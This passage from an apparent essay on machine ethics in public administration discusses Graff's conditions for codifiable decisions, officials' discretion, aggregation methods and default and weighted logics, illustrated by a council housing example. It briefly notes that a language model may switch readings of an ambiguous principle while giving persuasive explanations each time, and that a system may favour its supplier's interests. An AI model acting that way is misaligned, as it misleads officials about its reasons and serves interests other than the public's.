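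Graff imagines a care robot that learns from examples to stop a forgetful patient ordering food containing gluten. People would understand that the point is to prevent harm, but the robot may have learned to react to anything that looks like bread. It would then also stop the patient buying gluten-free bread when that comes on the market. Image classifiers, including some that were very accurate on their training images, have made stranger mistakes, such as calling a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that people would hardly notice.

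Good past results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without a serious error. Statisticians can then be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious error on cases drawn from the same mix is below about one in a thousand. That limit does not apply to kinds of case missing from the mix. Graff thinks moral decisions are especially exposed to this problem, because a training example can rarely include everything that might matter and because society keeps changing, as when recreational drones appeared in public places. He concludes that a trained system might act as well as a good person, or better, but that nobody could reliably predict this in advance.

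### Two conditions and two heuristics

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff suggests that a top-down or hybrid system might still work in a limited domain if the domain meets two conditions. People must be able to list all, or nearly all, the features that could matter morally in it, and to codify, without exceptions, how those features matter. The second condition allows rules that switch off other rules. A default rule, which holds unless a stronger reason defeats it, can therefore meet the condition if the people who write it can say what would defeat it. Rules of this kind are the basis of numeric default logic, the formal model Graff proposes for such limited systems.

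Nobody can check whether the conditions hold in every future case, so Graff adds two heuristics. The decision should belong to public morality, and it should not be one where officials ought to have discretion.

The idea of public morality comes from a 1978 essay by the Oxford philosopher Hampshire. He thought that in private life people reach moral conclusions from a large background of experience that they could not put into words, much as a translator finds the right phrase. Public morality has to be more explicit because, as Anthony Quinton explained Hampshire's view when reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, people in public office act as agents of the electorate. Hampshire also thought officials should pay more attention to calculating consequences. Graff adds that officials know little about the people their decisions affect or those people's values, so they should rely on features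 that most people would accept as relevant. McIntyre, in *Intention, Intellect, and Imagination*, a study of Hampshire, illustrates the contrast with a teacher, who must grade all students impartially, and parents, whom everyone would condemn for being impartial about whose children they fed.

In the same essay, Hampshire wrote that any situation has "an inexhaustible set of discriminable features". A situation keeps all of them when a government office deals with it, but public morality limits which ones an official may count. The authorities therefore partly decide whether a decision meets Graff's first condition. As with mandatory minimum sentences, a legislature could make almost any decision narrow by declaring most facts irrelevant. So a short list of relevant features is good evidence of a narrow decision only if there were good reasons for leaving the others out. Thomas Nagel gave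 a related warning in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, from the same volume. He wrote that because an office seems impersonal, people fall into the illusion that personal morality hardly applies to what its holder does.

### Triage, signals, sentences and fraud

Graff discusses disaster triage and the welfare case himself. The table extends his tests to signal timing and sentencing.

| Decision | Nearly all relevant features fit on a list | Exceptionless rules can state how they matter | Belongs to public morality | Discretion is out of place |
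|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster triage | Mostly | Yes, once an authority settles the disputed priorities | Yes | Mostly |
| Signal timing | Yes, in ordinary traffic | Yes, once the council sets priorities | Yes | Yes, except in unusual events |
| Sentencing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Welfare fraud findings | No, because of intent | No | Yes | No |

All four decisions belong to public morality, so the public-morality heuristic doesn't distinguish between them. It would rule out a robot that advised people on their friendships, but a public body's decisions will nearly always pass it. The four decisions differ in the other three columns.

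In disaster triage, medical staff have too few resources to treat everyone at once, so they must choose an order. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, and Graff thinks one reason is that people want the choice to be impersonal. A paramedic who recognises a neighbour among the injured should not treat him first for that reason. Field protocols typically ask whether a casualty can walk, is breathing, has a pulse and can follow a simple instruction, and four yes-or-no answers give only sixteen combinations. But a deaf casualty may fail to follow a spoken instruction and appear more badly hurt than he is. People also disagree about some priorities, such as whether to treat a nurse first if she could then help others. An authority has to settle these priorities before anyone can codify them. Graff also accepts that people may question whether triage should be impersonal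 at all.

Signal timing is narrow enough for similar reasons. Most of what matters at a junction is how many people are waiting, how long they have waited, how full the bus is and how near the queue is to the motorway. It also matters morally if a driver in the queue is taking a sick child to hospital, but the controller cannot detect this and could not rely on drivers' reports. Leaving it off the list of factors is reasonable because the delay is short and an ambulance can have priority. If a building near the junction is on fire and hundreds of people are crossing the road to get away, the usual list is no longer adequate and a police officer should be able to take over.

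Graff's phrase "nearly all" doesn't specify how many omissions a domain can tolerate, which should depend on how much harm each one does. Suppose one decision in a thousand depends on a fact that nobody listed. In a city whose signals run 480,000 cycles a day, 480 cycles would go wrong. If each made one person wait an extra half-minute, the total would be four hours of waiting a day, spread across many people. Among 10,000 sentences, ten would go wrong, and if each person served six months too long, those ten people would lose five years between them.

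Sentencing fails both conditions. An open-ended range of facts about an offender's life, such as the burglar's violent relative, may bear on what he deserves, and the same fact can count in opposite directions. Addiction may make an offender less culpable but more likely to reoffend, and how the two balance depends on the rest of the case. The United States tried to codify the decision anyway. As van Grunsven (2026) recounts in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 took away most of federal judges' discretion, and some liberal legislators supported it as a remedy for arbitrary sentences. The resulting guidelines used a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a simple program, ASSYST, to apply it. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. A legislature can write rules for sentencing, but the facts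 it leaves out may still matter to what the offender deserves.

Welfare fraud, unlike overpayment, requires intent. Software can establish that a parent received €900 too much, but it is much harder to write general rules for telling whether she lied or misread the form. Graff concludes that officials should not entrust this judgment to a rule-based system. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and officials had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

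The two failing decisions, sentencing and welfare, both include steps that pass. Calculating the legal maximum sentence or the size of an overpayment needs no moral sensitivity, so an authority would do better to test each step separately than to approve or reject the decision as a whole.

### Why the heuristics are provisional

People may reasonably disagree about whether officials should have discretion over a decision, as Americans did about sentencing. Even when they agree, Graff says, other reasons can outweigh the one the heuristics supply. He thinks people might decide that driving calls for personal discretion and still allow driverless cars with moral algorithms, because the cars would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause. Similarly, a crude sentencing grid might be an improvement in a country where defendants routinely bribe judges. A public body may also have good grounds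 to leave people in charge of a decision that passes every test, for example because the system costs too much.

The discretion heuristic is also partly circular. Officials are often given discretion because nobody can write adequate rules, and the two conditions were already meant to test for that. The heuristic adds something only where discretion has another justification, for instance that a person facing prison is entitled to have someone consider her case.

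### Language models

Graff's 2024 argument deals mainly with rule sets and with networks trained on labelled cases. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are also neural networks, but they can read a whole probation report and point out a violent relative even though nobody put violent relatives on a list, so Graff's objection to finite lists does not apply to them. His description of training also needs revision, because language models learn from explanations, apologies, quarrels and novels, which contain far more than a label marking an act as wrong. He wrote that nobody can ask a network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, but anyone can now type that request and get a revised answer.

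Early tests of how well the models notice what matters have produced different results. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that several models were worse than people at picking out morally relevant features among irrelevant details. But *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models named much the same features with and without such details.

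The premise about generalisation still holds. When a person says "I see your point" after a correction, listeners have some reason to expect better judgment next time, because they know roughly how people learn from being corrected. The same words from a language model are weak evidence of how it will handle the next case. If an official corrects the model during a conversation, the correction normally lasts only until the conversation ends. If the agency adds the correction to the model's standing instructions, it has in effect written another rule, though the model can apply it more flexibly than ordinary code could.

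Retraining might change the model's judgment more deeply, but it may also affect cases the agency did not mean to change. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that training a model on bad examples from one narrow subject can alter its behaviour far outside that subject. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that earlier training can make the effects of later training spread more widely, even when the two have different aims. An agency that trains a model to be less suspicious of missing receipts therefore cannot tell from that training alone whether the model will also become less suspicious of forged ones.

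Graff argues in his thesis that AI systems have no moral reasons of their own because they do not share the human form of life. A public body does not have to settle whether he is right, but it does need grounds for trusting a system with cases unlike those it was tested on, and fluent moral language does not provide them.

A model's ability to take in features that aren't on a fixed list can be a problem in public decisions. A model that reads everything in a benefit claim will also take in the claimant's spelling, postcode and politeness, none of which should affect the result. A fixed list omits some relevant features, but it also excludes those that must not influence the decision.

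Published rules can decide ordinary cases while a language model checks each file for anything unusual and refers those cases to an official. This partly avoids a dilemma Graff sees in hybrid systems: if the rules constrain what the system has learned, it misses unique features, and if the learned patterns override the rules, nobody can vouch for the result. The model here can override the rules only by sending the case to a person. It will still miss some unusual cases, and whoever relies on it has to find out how many.

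### Discretion and differences among officials

Some reasons for leaving decisions to officials would remain even if software improved. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called inspectors, social workers, police officers and others who deal with the public directly "street-level bureaucrats" (Harvard Kennedy School, *How AI can empower city workers make decisions*). *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes two defences of these officials' discretion. Lipsky's is the practical one that no agency can write instructions for every case, so officials have to interpret them on the spot. A system that could process enough information would weaken this defence, and language models already do so to some extent.

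The other defence, from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, depends on officials having different dispositions. One is strict about the rules, another is quick to sympathise, and a third worries about waste. These dispositions correct and complement each other, and some officials will question a bad instruction or report it outside the agency. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. Schmitz and Bryson think this may be optimistic, since a system may also favour its supplier's interests. They add that a less varied bureaucracy may be worse at resisting extreme policies.

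Replacing caseworkers with a single AI system can reduce the chance that an unjust instruction meets an objection. If each of ten caseworkers has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one system with the same 10 per cent chance replaces them all, the chance of an objection falls to 10 per cent. Real caseworkers share training, managers and office gossip, so the gain from having ten of them is smaller, but an agency loses all of it by replacing them.

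Variation among officials can be arbitrary. A claimant whose case goes to a strict official gets no benefit from a sympathetic colleague. Van Grunsven, who defends judicial discretion, takes this problem seriously and quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on the "apparent randomness" of human prediction in criminal justice, which algorithms could in principle remove. Discretion also does not guarantee variety. Van Grunsven reports that employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force. That figure does not prove bias, since strong claims may have settled before trial, but it gives little sign that judges were correcting one another.

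An agency can keep much of what Zacka values without letting outcomes depend on who is on duty. Officials can differ in what they notice, which cases they refer upwards and which instructions they challenge, while guidelines and appeals make outcomes for similar people more consistent. This matters a great deal in sentencing and welfare. Nobody benefits if traffic lights weigh people's needs differently from one junction to the next, but the city still needs several people with different concerns to review the priorities that all the lights follow.

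An authority can put these questions to anyone who proposes a system for a particular decision:

- When experienced officials went through a sample of difficult past cases, including successful appeals, how many turned on a fact that is not on the system's list?
- Does each fact on the list always count in the same direction, and if not, can someone write down when it changes?
- Who left the other facts out, for what reason, and with what authority?
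- Does any entry require a judgment about intention, sincerity or a relationship, and who will make it?
- If officials now have discretion, is that only because rules are hard to write, or is the person affected entitled to have someone consider the case?
- How will the system recognise a case that does not fit, and who will receive it in time to act?
- What does one overlooked fact cost the person affected, and can anyone undo the harm?
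- Once every case follows the same standard, who will still be in a position to notice that the standard is wrong?

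## Choosing the moral standards and writing them into the system

Suppose a council has one empty flat and two families who need it. Family A's landlord is evicting them, and in four weeks they will have nowhere to live. Family B has a home, but the damp in it makes their daughter's asthma worse, and they have been on the waiting list for five years. Assume everyone agrees that only homelessness, ill health and waiting time matter here, which makes the decision narrow enough for a system to support. Before the council can write the program, it still has to decide how much each of these matters, and whether two smaller needs can outweigh a greater one.

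### Whose standards

Where the legislature has settled a question, its answer binds the council. A statute might require councils to consider homelessness and forbid them to consider religion, and no local survey could change that. But if a statute lists considerations without ranking them, somebody else has to rank them.

Doctors can tell the council how much a dry flat would help the girl's asthma, but they have no special authority on how many months of waiting her attacks should count for. Residents have views on that, though most will never need the flat. The two families know most about their own lives, but each has an interest in a ranking that puts it first. That leaves the elected councillors, who can hear from all these people, vote on a ranking in public and lose their seats over it.

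The people affected should still control some of the standards. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) discusses proposals to let people choose the ethical settings of their own driverless cars. Supporters say a compulsory setting would be paternalistic, but Thoma points out that this is true only if the choice was rightfully the owner's. By the same reasoning, family B can decide whether a dry flat is worth a longer journey to school, but not how much family A's homelessness counts.

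### One decision or thousands

Thoma's main subject is the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that cannot itself be responsible acts on somebody's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. It might represent a "low-level" agent, the person who would otherwise have faced the individual choice, such as a driver or a housing officer. Or it might represent a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls many such choices at once. Which of these it represents affects how cautious it should be.

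In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre has to choose between an accident where its team will certainly save one person and another where the team has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The gamble has the higher expected number of survivors, 1.5, so a risk-neutral system always chooses it. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

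Suppose a designer has to set one policy for a hundred such choices, with independent outcomes. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The risky one saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that caution looks unreasonable from the designer's position. Designers usually build in risk neutrality anyway, because the standard method is to specify a goal and make the system maximise its expected value. But they rarely ask on whose behalf they are doing so.

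Repetition helps less when the gamble is only slightly better on average than the cautious choice. Thoma also gives a version in which the gamble has only a 34 per cent chance of success, for an expected 1.02 survivors. Over a hundred choices, the risky policy would save fewer people than the cautious one about 46 per cent of the time, and it would take roughly 27,000 choices to bring that figure down to 1 per cent. Repetition also helps only if the outcomes are independent. If the centre's model overstates the chance of success everywhere, and the true figure is 30 per cent, repetition makes it more likely that the risky policy will save fewer people.

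Judging a policy by its total can also obscure who loses out. Under the risky policy, the team abandons a hundred people it could certainly have saved. Thoma mentions a related worry that maximising expected value cannot distinguish between choosing which of two people to harm and tossing a fair coin to decide, although the coin seems fairer.

A council that sets a housing policy is a high-level agent, so it has good reason to look at the results across all its cases, and it can do that while still limiting the risk to any one household. But its officers will meet the families one at a time, and a recommendation that makes sense as part of a policy may look indefensible in a single case. Thoma sees something unfair in holding users responsible for choices they could not control and that only a high-level view can justify.

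### Values, risks and opinions

The rescue centre only had to combine possible outcomes, but the council also has to combine different needs, and perhaps the views of different people. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) treat these as three separate operations in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Value aggregation combines the moral considerations that bear on an option, such as homelessness and ill health. Uncertainty aggregation combines an option's possible outcomes, taking account of how likely each is. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of several people.

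They also divide a machine's moral decision into stages. In evaluation, the system identifies the relevant features of each option and compares the options. In assessment, it sorts them into permissible and impermissible. In the decision, it selects a permissible option and carries it out. Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the war photograph of a naked child. If removal scores 3 points, leaving the post up scores 4, and any positive score is good enough, both options are permissible and leaving it up is better. If preserving history comes before everything else, leaving it up is the only permissible option. The post stays up either way, but only in the first case could a moderator remove it without doing wrong. A council also has to be clear about whether its system's output means "family B has the stronger claim" or "the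 council must house family B", because an officer may want to depart from it.

Many AI developers prefer social aggregation. Because people disagree about moral theory, training a system on what people want seems safer than picking a theory for them. Baum and Slavkovik reply that this only makes the moral choices less visible. Someone still decides whose views to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. Suppose three residents compare the two families on a scale where positive numbers favour A, and two give +0.1 while the third gives −0.5. A majority vote gives the flat to A, but the average is −0.1, which favours B. This survey cannot settle whether strong feelings should count for more than mild ones, because the council needs to know that before it can interpret the result.

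Each person's judgment may also be more complicated than the model of it. Researchers who want a system to reflect people's moral views usually show them pairs of imaginary cases and fit a model to their choices, often a linear one that multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To check whether people decide this way, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public, asking them which of two patients should receive a kidney and why.

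Some participants awarded points for favourable features. But ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so a feature mattered only past a certain level, or mattered more at some levels than at others. Participants also simplified hard cases by dropping features, and four changed opinions they had given earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of some judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

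Twenty interviews cannot show how common each way of thinking is, and the participants were not deciding real cases. But the interviews do show how a fitted model can misrepresent people. Suppose a resident believes that waiting time should count only after three years. A linear model fitted to her answers will still give a family some credit for waiting one year. If she thought harder and changed her mind halfway through the survey, the model will average her new view with the one she gave up.

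De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, offer a five-step framework for administrators who have to make such choices. It combines measures of harm and benefit, moral principles for weighing them, technical criteria for the AI system and methods for resolving conflicts between values. They apply it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

They define harm as a negative effect on someone's well-being, and suggest measuring well-being with existing questionnaires about people's feelings, satisfaction with life, and sense of purpose and growth. The reason against causing a harm is stronger when the harm is more severe, and weaker when it would have happened anyway. It is also stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size, which philosophers call the harm–benefit asymmetry. A benefits agency should therefore put more effort into not wrongly cutting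 people off than into paying everyone else slightly faster.

When two values conflict, an administrator should first find out whether the conflict is fundamental. Often it is not, and people can settle it by appealing to shared commitments, deliberating or using decision theory. If the values have no common standard of comparison, de Fine Licht and Folland recommend relying on a fair procedure. This is sensible advice, though people who disagree about the values may also disagree about who should take part in the procedure.

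In the flat example, who is harmed depends on how harm is defined. On a counterfactual account, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it, so giving the flat to either A or B harms the other, who would otherwise have got it. On a causal account, a decision harms people only if it directly makes them worse off. The landlord makes A homeless, while the council would merely be failing to help, so the asymmetry gives A no extra protection. De Fine Licht and Folland also had to choose a number to express the asymmetry. They adjusted it until it gave consistent results across philosophers' standard examples, but those examples may be a poor guide to decisions about rent arrears.

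### Rules in order of priority

Once the council has chosen its standards, it needs a format for writing them down. The philosopher John Horty represents reasons as default rules. His logic adapts one by Raymond Reiter, which adds such rules to an ordinary logical theory (*Reasons as Defaults*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which uses Horty's logic for artificial moral agents, defines a default theory as having three parts, ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩, where *W* is a set of known facts, *D* is a set of default rules of the form *X* → *Y*, and < ranks some rules above others.

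For the flat, the council might write:

- *δ*₁: A faces homelessness → A gets the flat
- *δ*₂: damp is harming B's daughter → B gets the flat
- *δ*₃: B has waited five years → B gets the flat

It then ranks *δ*₁ above the other two. The system first finds the rules whose conditions hold, which here is all three. It then looks for a set of rules it can apply together. The set must contain every triggered rule unless the rule's conclusion contradicts the rest of the set or a higher-ranking triggered rule defeats it. Only one family can have the flat, and *δ*₁ outranks both its rivals, so the set contains *δ*₁ alone and A gets the flat. The output can include the winning reason and the ones it defeated. *δ*₂ stays in the system and can still apply in later cases. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which builds a current AI architecture on Horty's logic, counts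 this as an advantage of reasons over rigid rules.

The ranking can vary from case to case. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes default theories with a fixed order from those in which further rules set the order. The council could add a rule that *δ*₂ outranks *δ*₁ if the girl has been in hospital this year. It could also add one that excludes *δ*₁ if the landlord withdraws the eviction notice.

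If the council has not ranked two conflicting rules, the logic allows two sets of conclusions, one giving the flat to A and the other to B, and the system cannot choose between them. This may accurately describe the moral situation. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, recall Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could not decide whether to join the Free French or stay at home with his mother, and whose reasons seem impossible to compare. They also imagine someone who has promised a private dinner on the same night to each of two identical twins, so that neither promise is stronger. Even if the council's conflict is of this kind, it still has to decide who gets the flat.

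A more serious problem is that a system that only ranks reasons cannot add them together. Nair and Horty describe Max, who would rather not travel to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. Such a system would conclude that Max should stay home, because the inconvenience outranks each reason to go taken separately.

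The council could avoid this by adding a fourth rule that combines illness and waiting time and ranks above homelessness. But with ten possible needs there would again be about a thousand combinations, and the council would have to consider where each one ranks.

### Weights in place of ranks

Graff developed numeric default logic to deal with this problem. The basic formulas appeared before his doctoral thesis, in a conference volume, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). The logic turns the rules into a network. Every proposition and every default rule is a node *n* with a numerical value *V*(*n*), and every connection *c* between nodes has a value too. For a proposition *P*, such as "A gets the flat", the system adds up what comes in:

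*V*(*P*) = *g*( Σᵢ *V*(*n*ᵢ) · *V*(*c*ᵢ) )

For a default rule *δ*, it multiplies:

*V*(*δ*) = *g*( Πᵢ *V*(*n*ᵢ) · *V*(*c*ᵢ) )

The function *g* converts the total into the node's final value. It may leave the number unchanged or turn it into a yes or no. The system accepts *P* if the total, before *g* converts it, is above a positive threshold, and accepts "not *P*" if the total is below a negative one.

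Suppose the council gives homelessness a weight of 0.6, the daughter's illness 0.4 and the five-year wait 0.3. Reasons for B count against giving the flat to A, so the total is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. With both thresholds at zero, B gets the flat. If the council set them at 0.15 and −0.15, the system would reach no conclusion. The council can use a gap between the thresholds to send close cases to an officer.

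The two formulas differ because some considerations favour or oppose an action, while others change the strength of another reason, a distinction Graff takes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. An intensifier multiplies a reason's weight by more than 1, an attenuator by a number between 0 and 1, and a disabler by 0. If B turned down a suitable flat last year, the council might halve the weight of B's waiting time. B's reasons then come to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, less than A's 0.6, so A gets the flat. If the landlord withdraws the eviction notice, A's 0.6 becomes 0.

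The numbers could come from a vote or from examples. Graff proposed in 2023 that, because the network resembles a neural network, it might learn through backpropagation from cases people had already judged. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and changes the weights to reduce it. At the time he called this "an uncertain aspiration", partly because some of his nodes switch abruptly between 0 and 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect that the method can measure. Graff's thesis sketches a learning procedure of this kind.

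Suppose a panel gives the flat to A although the network had ranked B higher. One correction might raise A's weight by 0.04 and lower each of B's by the same amount, so that A totals 0.64 and B 0.62. The network now ranks A higher, but the weight for a sick child has also fallen from 0.4 to 0.36 in every other case. A family with a claim weighted at 0.38 would now rank above one whose claim is a sick child, although nobody on the panel considered that comparison. The council can at least see this happen, because each node stands for a proposition or rule that people can read.

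Graff interprets the result as something like an act's degree of rightness, an idealised version of feeling strongly or only somewhat obliged to do something. The weights are not probabilities. Few people could say whether they feel obliged to degree 0.6 or 0.65, yet in this case a change of 0.1 produces a tie. The 2023 version also cannot handle loops. A single proposition is enough for two families, but with three, each family's claim counts against the other two, so the claims' values depend on one another. Graff suggested recalculating all the values repeatedly until they settle.

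### Expert judgments and layers of values

Learning from judged cases is older than Graff's logic. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes GenEth, which Michael and Susan Anderson published in 2014, as a program that learns ethical principles from examples. Ethicists describe pairs of actions, say how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties, and state which action is right. The program then searches for a general principle that agrees with all their answers. It learns minimum differences between two actions on each duty, rather than weights that it multiplies and adds.

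A principle for housing might be to prefer one family over another if it scores at least 2 points higher on homelessness and no more than 1 point lower on health. Suppose family A scores 2 on homelessness and 0 on health, while family B scores 0 on homelessness and 2 on health. A is 2 points ahead on homelessness but 2 points behind on health, so the principle does not favour A. Unless another clause covers the case, the experts have to judge it. An official can easily trace the output by looking up the clause and the cases behind it.

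The weakness of this approach is that it relies on experts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite research that found professional ethicists' judgments to be as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. A program that fits the ethicists' answers perfectly will reproduce these faults as principles. Even if the ethicists all agreed about the flat, they would not have the councillors' authority to decide.

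Badea's own system, MARS, leaves the ranking of values to its user. The user lists the available actions and the values at stake, and for each value marks an action +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if it does neither. The user also sorts the values into layers, or strata. A value in a higher stratum always takes precedence, however many lower values are on the other side. Within a stratum, one version of the system, the additive model, adds up each action's marks. If two actions tie, it moves down to the next stratum.

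Badea illustrates this with a case from the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal will die without insulin, and he can take some from Carla's house without her knowledge. Taking it promotes Hal's life but demotes Carla's life and her property rights. If Hal's life has a stratum to itself above the other values, he should take the insulin. If both lives share the top stratum, they cancel out, so the decision depends on Carla's property rights and Hal should leave the insulin, even though he will die.

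The second verdict depends on very coarse marks. Each life gets a mark of 1, even though Hal's death is nearly certain and Carla is only in danger. Badea notes that the marks could span a wider range, and that a weighted version can make some values in a stratum count for more than others.

In the housing case, the council's choice of strata can determine who gets the flat before anyone considers the families. If the council puts homelessness above health and waiting time, A gets the flat, and would still get it if B had ten other needs. If all three values share one stratum, giving the flat to A scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and giving it to B scores +1, so B gets it. Separate strata suit values that should never give way to those below them. For other values, this ordering is too strict, because it would put a family at slight risk of homelessness ahead of one with a gravely ill child.

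### Principles that people justify and facts that machines learn

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to any method that takes its moral principles from data, because the way people behave does not show how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users how to hold a conversation, began repeating their racist remarks. Records of past decisions may show that housing officers tended to pass over single fathers, but not whether they were right to. Getting from what people value to what a machine should do takes a further moral principle, such as that machines ought to share human values whatever they are, and that principle needs its own defence. A council that follows a residents' survey must also defend doing so, although it can at least argue that residents are entitled to a say.

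In their alternative, the system's rules are action plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do *A*", and people supply ethical principles that they can justify independently. Three of these principles, concerning generalisation, autonomy and utility, are expressed in formal logic. Applying each principle to an action plan yields a test proposition, a factual statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Machine learning then helps to find out whether it is true.

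A system that allocates housing might use the plan "if a family has an eviction notice, offer it the next flat". Roughly, a plan satisfies the generalisation principle if it would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reason acted on it. Here the test proposition might be that a notice would still identify the families in most urgent need once every family that could obtain one had done so. A model trained on records of earlier schemes could estimate how likely that is. If friendly landlords would issue notices on request, the plan fails.

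This separates moral errors from factual ones, so a statistician can challenge the estimate and a councillor can challenge the principle. But passing the tests shows only that a plan is not ruled out. "Homeless families first" and "longest wait first" might both pass, and the council would still have to choose between them and defend the three principles to residents who have never heard of them.

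A language model is by far the easiest of these systems to set up, because nobody has to draw up a table of weights. The council writes its principles in ordinary English, adds the families' files and asks for a recommendation with reasons. Developers can also use written principles in training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then learns from the results.

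But ordinary English is often ambiguous. "Give the flat to the family in greatest need" could mean the family with the most serious single need, which is A, or the family with the most need altogether, which may be B. A housing officer might notice the ambiguity and ask, but a language model may adopt one reading, switch to the other when someone rewords the file, and give a persuasive explanation each time. Only testing can address the separate problem of whether its stated reasons produced the recommendation. One way to reduce the risk is to have the model extract the facts from the families' files and use a published rule to weigh them.

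### Strongest reason or total weight

The ambiguity in "greatest need" affects all these methods. With the same families and the same weights, Horty's ranked rules gave the flat to A and Graff's sum gave it to B. Pandzic and Graff's *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* describes two other ways to combine reasons, one that applies them selectively and one that pools all the reasons for and against. *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024) defines several classes of numerical methods and compares them by the principles they satisfy. The table applies four simple rules to the flat.

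| Rule for combining reasons | A | B | Who gets the flat | What the rule assumes about need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reason wins | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | No number of lesser needs outweighs a greater one |
| Add the weights | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | B | Every need counts in full, so lesser needs can outweigh a greater one |
| Each further need adds less | 0.6 | 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58 | A | A second need matters less to a family that already has one |
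| Average the weights | 0.6 | (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.35 | A | A further need can weaken a claim |

The council can reject averaging, because B would score higher if it hid its five-year wait. The other three rules are all defensible, and logic can't settle which to use. Someone who thinks the council's first duty is to whoever is worst off will score each family by its strongest reason, while someone who wants to relieve as much need as possible will add each family's reasons together. The choice of rule decides which family gets a home here, even though a programmer may make it in one line of code.

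Adding up needs and letting the strongest one win can both give implausible results. If needs are added, seven minor inconveniences worth 0.1 each come to 0.7 and outweigh homelessness. If the strongest need wins, a family with one need of 0.6 comes before a family with three needs of 0.59. The council might compromise by adding only the needs above some minimum. With a minimum of 0.25, both of B's needs count and B gets the flat, but with a minimum of 0.35, the asthma is the only one of B's needs that counts and A gets it.

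Adding the numbers also makes sense only if they measure how much each factor matters. If the councillors chose 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 only to rank homelessness first, illness second and waiting third, they could equally have chosen 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and A would have won under every rule in the table. Before adding the numbers, the council has to ask the councillors directly whether illness and a long wait together should outweigh homelessness.

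The needs may also overlap. Nair and Horty warn that reasons can behave differently in combination. Two symptoms might each be a reason to give a patient a certain drug, but together point to a disease for which the drug is wrong. Family B may have waited five years because few flats were dry enough for the girl. Her asthma would then have caused part of the wait, and adding the two needs would count it twice. If a quarter of the 0.3 for the wait is due to the asthma, B's total falls to 0.625, still ahead of A's 0.6. If half of it is, B's total falls to 0.55 and A gets the flat.

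Councillors are more likely to have opinions about particular families than about summation. Before they approve any weights, the council can show them a dozen invented pairs of families like A and B, chosen so that the rules give different results, and ask who should get the flat and why. As the kidney interviews suggest, their answers may not fit any simple rule, in which case they have to discuss which answers to give up. The council can publish the rule they settle on, along with the pairs for which the other rules give a different result. When families' scores are too close to separate, the council can draw lots or leave the choice to an officer.

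## Setting up sentencing support

Sentencing is harder than deciding which of the two families gets the flat. The families want the flat for much the same reason and its purpose is clear, but punishment has several aims, which can call for different sentences. Callum, an invented offender, is 19. He broke into an empty house and took a laptop and some jewellery. His country's guidelines give a starting point of 24 months in prison for a burglary like this.

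If the aim is to give a 19-year-old burglar what he deserves, the court has to ask how much harm he did and how far he is to blame. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 35, because he is more impulsive and more easily led. That might reduce his sentence from 24 months to 18. If the aim is prevention, the court has to ask what he and others will do next. Prison stops him burgling houses while he is inside, and it may deter others. On this view, a high risk of reoffending might add eight months.

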